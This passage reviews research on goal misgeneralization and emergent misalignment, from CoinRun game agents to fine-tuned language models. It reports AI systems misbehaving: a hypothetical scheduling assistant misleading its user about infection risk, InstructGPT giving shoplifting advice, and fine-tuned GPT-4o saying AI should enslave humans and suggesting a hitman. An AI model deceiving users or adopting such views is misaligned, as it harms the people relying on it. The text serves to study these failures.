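
The proxies in the games may often have been easy to correct because the experimenters knew which feature to vary. In CoinRun, moving the coin in 2% of training levels made a large difference. Shah and colleagues describe an imaginary scheduling assistant that trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, when its user always met friends in restaurants. During the pandemic, the assistant keeps booking restaurants and misleads the user about the risk of infection. Nobody had thought to include a pandemic in its training.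 Many features of the world stay fixed during training, and developers can't vary them all.

### Why bounded training might give bounded aims

The best case against generalizing from the games starts with how limited the agents' mistakes were. Each agent that pursued a proxy pursued something in its level, such as a corner, a colour or a key. In a report on AI that provides services, such as translation or design, Drexler gives general reasons to expect such limits and argues that very capable systems needn't be agents with open-ended goals.

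Drexler accepts that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal, and concludes that great intelligence can serve a small goal. Google's translation system, for example, had no goal beyond translating the sentence it was given, and a more intelligent translator wouldn't need one. Gathering extra resources or ensuring one's own survival brings no net benefit for a task with limited scope and duration.

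Stronger optimization should then make a system more focused, provided that developers count wasted computation and unwanted side effects against it. Drexler compares this to vehicle design, where making a car better at racing makes it worse at carrying passengers. A system is also limited by its inputs, because it will lack any information that is missing from them in both training and use, unless it can infer that information. A CoinRun agent can't have the goal of influencing its programmers if nothing in its inputs would let it represent a programmer.

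Drexler also distinguishes the reward from what a trained agent values, since an agent shaped by rewards needn't seek them. The game results fit this well. The CoinRun agent doesn't behave as though it wanted a high score, because it passes up the coin, the only thing that would give it one.

These arguments concern the task developers set, but goal misgeneralization is a gap between that task and what the system learns to pursue. Opening chests is a small, bounded task, and optimization should discourage wasted effort. But training never included a spare key, so optimizing on those levels could not have taught the agent to leave one behind. An agent can therefore learn a goal that is less bounded than its task.

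Drexler doesn't claim that the service model removes all danger. One example in the report is a reinforcement learning system with internet access whose objective is to bring as much money as possible into certain accounts. It might profit from a falling share price by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. The report also warns that many services working together could start to behave like an agent that nobody intended to build, and calls for more research on avoiding this.

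Experiments in these games can't settle the disagreement. The agents' aims may have stayed inside the game because the reward concerned only the game, or because the network had never encountered anything else. Both conditions are present in Procgen, just as the coin and the end wall appear together in CoinRun training. Separating the two explanations requires systems that know about much more than the task they are training on.

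### Agents that see more than one frame

Shah and colleagues describe several such systems. The most informative is the sphere-visiting agent, which learned to follow an expert bot and kept following when a misleading bot took the expert's place. This agent had more information to act on than a Procgen agent, because it could remember the order of the spheres after the expert disappeared and its input included the rewards it had just received.

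When the agent began to collect penalties, it had enough information to notice that something was wrong. An agent whose goal was reward would have stopped following the bot and explored. This one had come to rely on another agent's behaviour, a broader proxy than a corner or a colour, but it did not try to influence the bot or the reward. The result supports Drexler's distinction between what trains an agent and what the agent pursues, but weakens any hope that showing a system its reward is enough to correct its goal.

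Another agent trained continuously and was rewarded for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left. At first it was so bad at chopping that getting better always increased its reward, and it soon became good enough to clear nearly all the trees in most copies of its environment. It then received almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In a version where trees couldn't grow back once they were all gone, it drove them extinct. Even when further training corrects a wrong goal, it can't always undo what the agent has already done.

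A model with broad knowledge of the world can still make a narrow error. The same researchers gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of arithmetic dialogues in which the model had to ask the user for the values of two unknown variables before answering. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied by asking what 6 was. It seemed to have picked up the rule of always asking at least one question, and the mistake stayed within the arithmetic task. However, the researchers only prompted the model and didn't change its weights.

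Their last example is less certain. InstructGPT, a language model trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It might have learned to be informative even when this was harmful. But the people who rated its answers in training were told to put helpfulness first, so they may have rewarded answers like this one, in which case the goal didn't misgeneralize.

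None of the five examples involves an agent interfering with its reward mechanism or its overseers. Shah and colleagues also acknowledge that they designed many of these examples to produce goal misgeneralization, which makes them weak evidence about how common it is.

### When a narrow lesson changes a language model broadly

Later experiments on language models produced much broader effects. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests.

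The model also gave misaligned answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. It said that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband. Across eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. The rate also depends heavily on the choice of questions, since it was only 6% in an earlier version of the study that used 48 questions fixed in advance.

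The control experiments suggest that the model was responding to what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions, and not only to the code. Training on secure code didn't have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance for teaching. Betley and colleagues got a similar result by training on number sequences that contained numbers such as 666 and 911. They had generated the sequences with a model told to be evil, then removed that instruction from the training data.

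These results are evidence that narrow training doesn't always have narrow effects. Systems with broad knowledge may be able to stay focused on a bounded task, as Drexler expected, but they don't do so automatically. Some of the answers concern the relationship between AI and the people who control it, a subject no Procgen agent could have had a view on.

These results don't show that the fine-tuned models acquired a goal beyond their task, because a model can say that AI should rule the world without trying to bring it about. The models were more willing to deceive in some tests, but Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and "non-goal-directed" and distinguish it from goal misgeneralization. They also caution that their tests may not predict how much harm a model could do in practice.

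The training was different too. The CoinRun agent learned the wrong thing from a correct reward, whereas the language model was trained on examples of bad behaviour, imitated them, and then behaved badly elsewhere. The language model is therefore a poor test of the claim that a correct reward can leave a system with the wrong goal.

Researchers studying these models, like those studying game agents, have to separate a change in behaviour from a loss of skill. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) introduces a benchmark for this purpose. It compares each model with one fine-tuned on harmless data, tests both outside the training subject, and measures their capabilities separately. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment differed considerably in which behaviours had changed. A single rate can therefore hide what a model has learned, much as an average score hid the CoinRun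 agent's proxy.

### What the model knew before the narrow training

The two kinds of system probably differ mainly in what they had learned beforehand. The standard Procgen agent starts with random weights and learns everything from one game. A language model has already been trained on a vast amount of text about honest and dishonest people, careful and reckless experts, and AI that turns against humans. Because it has already learned what a malicious assistant is like, a few thousand examples of insecure code only have to make it behave more like one.

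Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, tested this idea on the language model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed the same response twice, once after an instruction that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the speaker as careful. Because the response was identical, the difference in internal activity reflected how the model represented the speaker. Across four unrelated subject areas, these differences lay largely along the same few directions.

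Blocking those directions during harmful fine-tuning reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Blocking the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding activity along the original directions to a model without the harmful training also produced misaligned answers, up to 45.4% at the highest strength.

This is good evidence that the broad effect uses something already present in the network. But the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so part of the drop to zero may be because the training failed. The one model tested had already been trained to follow instructions, so the results don't show whether these directions came from ordinary text or from that later training. Betley and colleagues found broad misalignment in a model without such later training, which makes ordinary text the more likely source of at least some of the effect.

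The same study also gives a reason to be cautious about the role of intentions. When Nadaf fine-tuned the model on insecure code, 1.8 to 5.2% of its answers were misaligned. When the same code was presented as teaching material, 4.5 to 8.0% were, so the difference that Betley and colleagues found was missing or reversed. A small difference in the expected direction appeared only in how the first training step changed the model's probabilities.

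Other work points to what the model had learned earlier. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity as it read test questions before the narrow fine-tuning, and could use it to predict how well aligned the model's answers to those questions would be afterwards. This worked even with activity from the original model, which had learned only from text. The result doesn't prove that the earlier activity caused the later answers, but it suggests that the broad change isn't arbitrary.

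Separately fine-tuned models also develop similar internal directions associated with misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) points out that this doesn't show that they use the same components to produce the behaviour. Two networks can represent a reckless speaker similarly but use different components to turn that representation into words.

The same process occurs on a tiny scale in Brown and Young's mazes. An agent that already preferred red learned comparatively little about crosses when its new target was a red cross. Its earlier learning determined what it took from the new training. But it had learned only about colours and shapes, so the new training could draw only on preferences for those.

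The game agents thus pursued a specific wrong goal but knew nothing beyond the game, while the language models changed broadly without acquiring any specific goal. An experiment that combined the two would be more informative than either. A researcher could train a language model agent by reinforcement learning on a text version of keys-and-chests, with a correct reward for opening chests, and then give it unrelated jobs that involve a budget or storage space. If it hoarded those too, while an identical model trained with spare keys did not, then a correct reward in a narrow game would have produced a wrong goal that applied outside the game.
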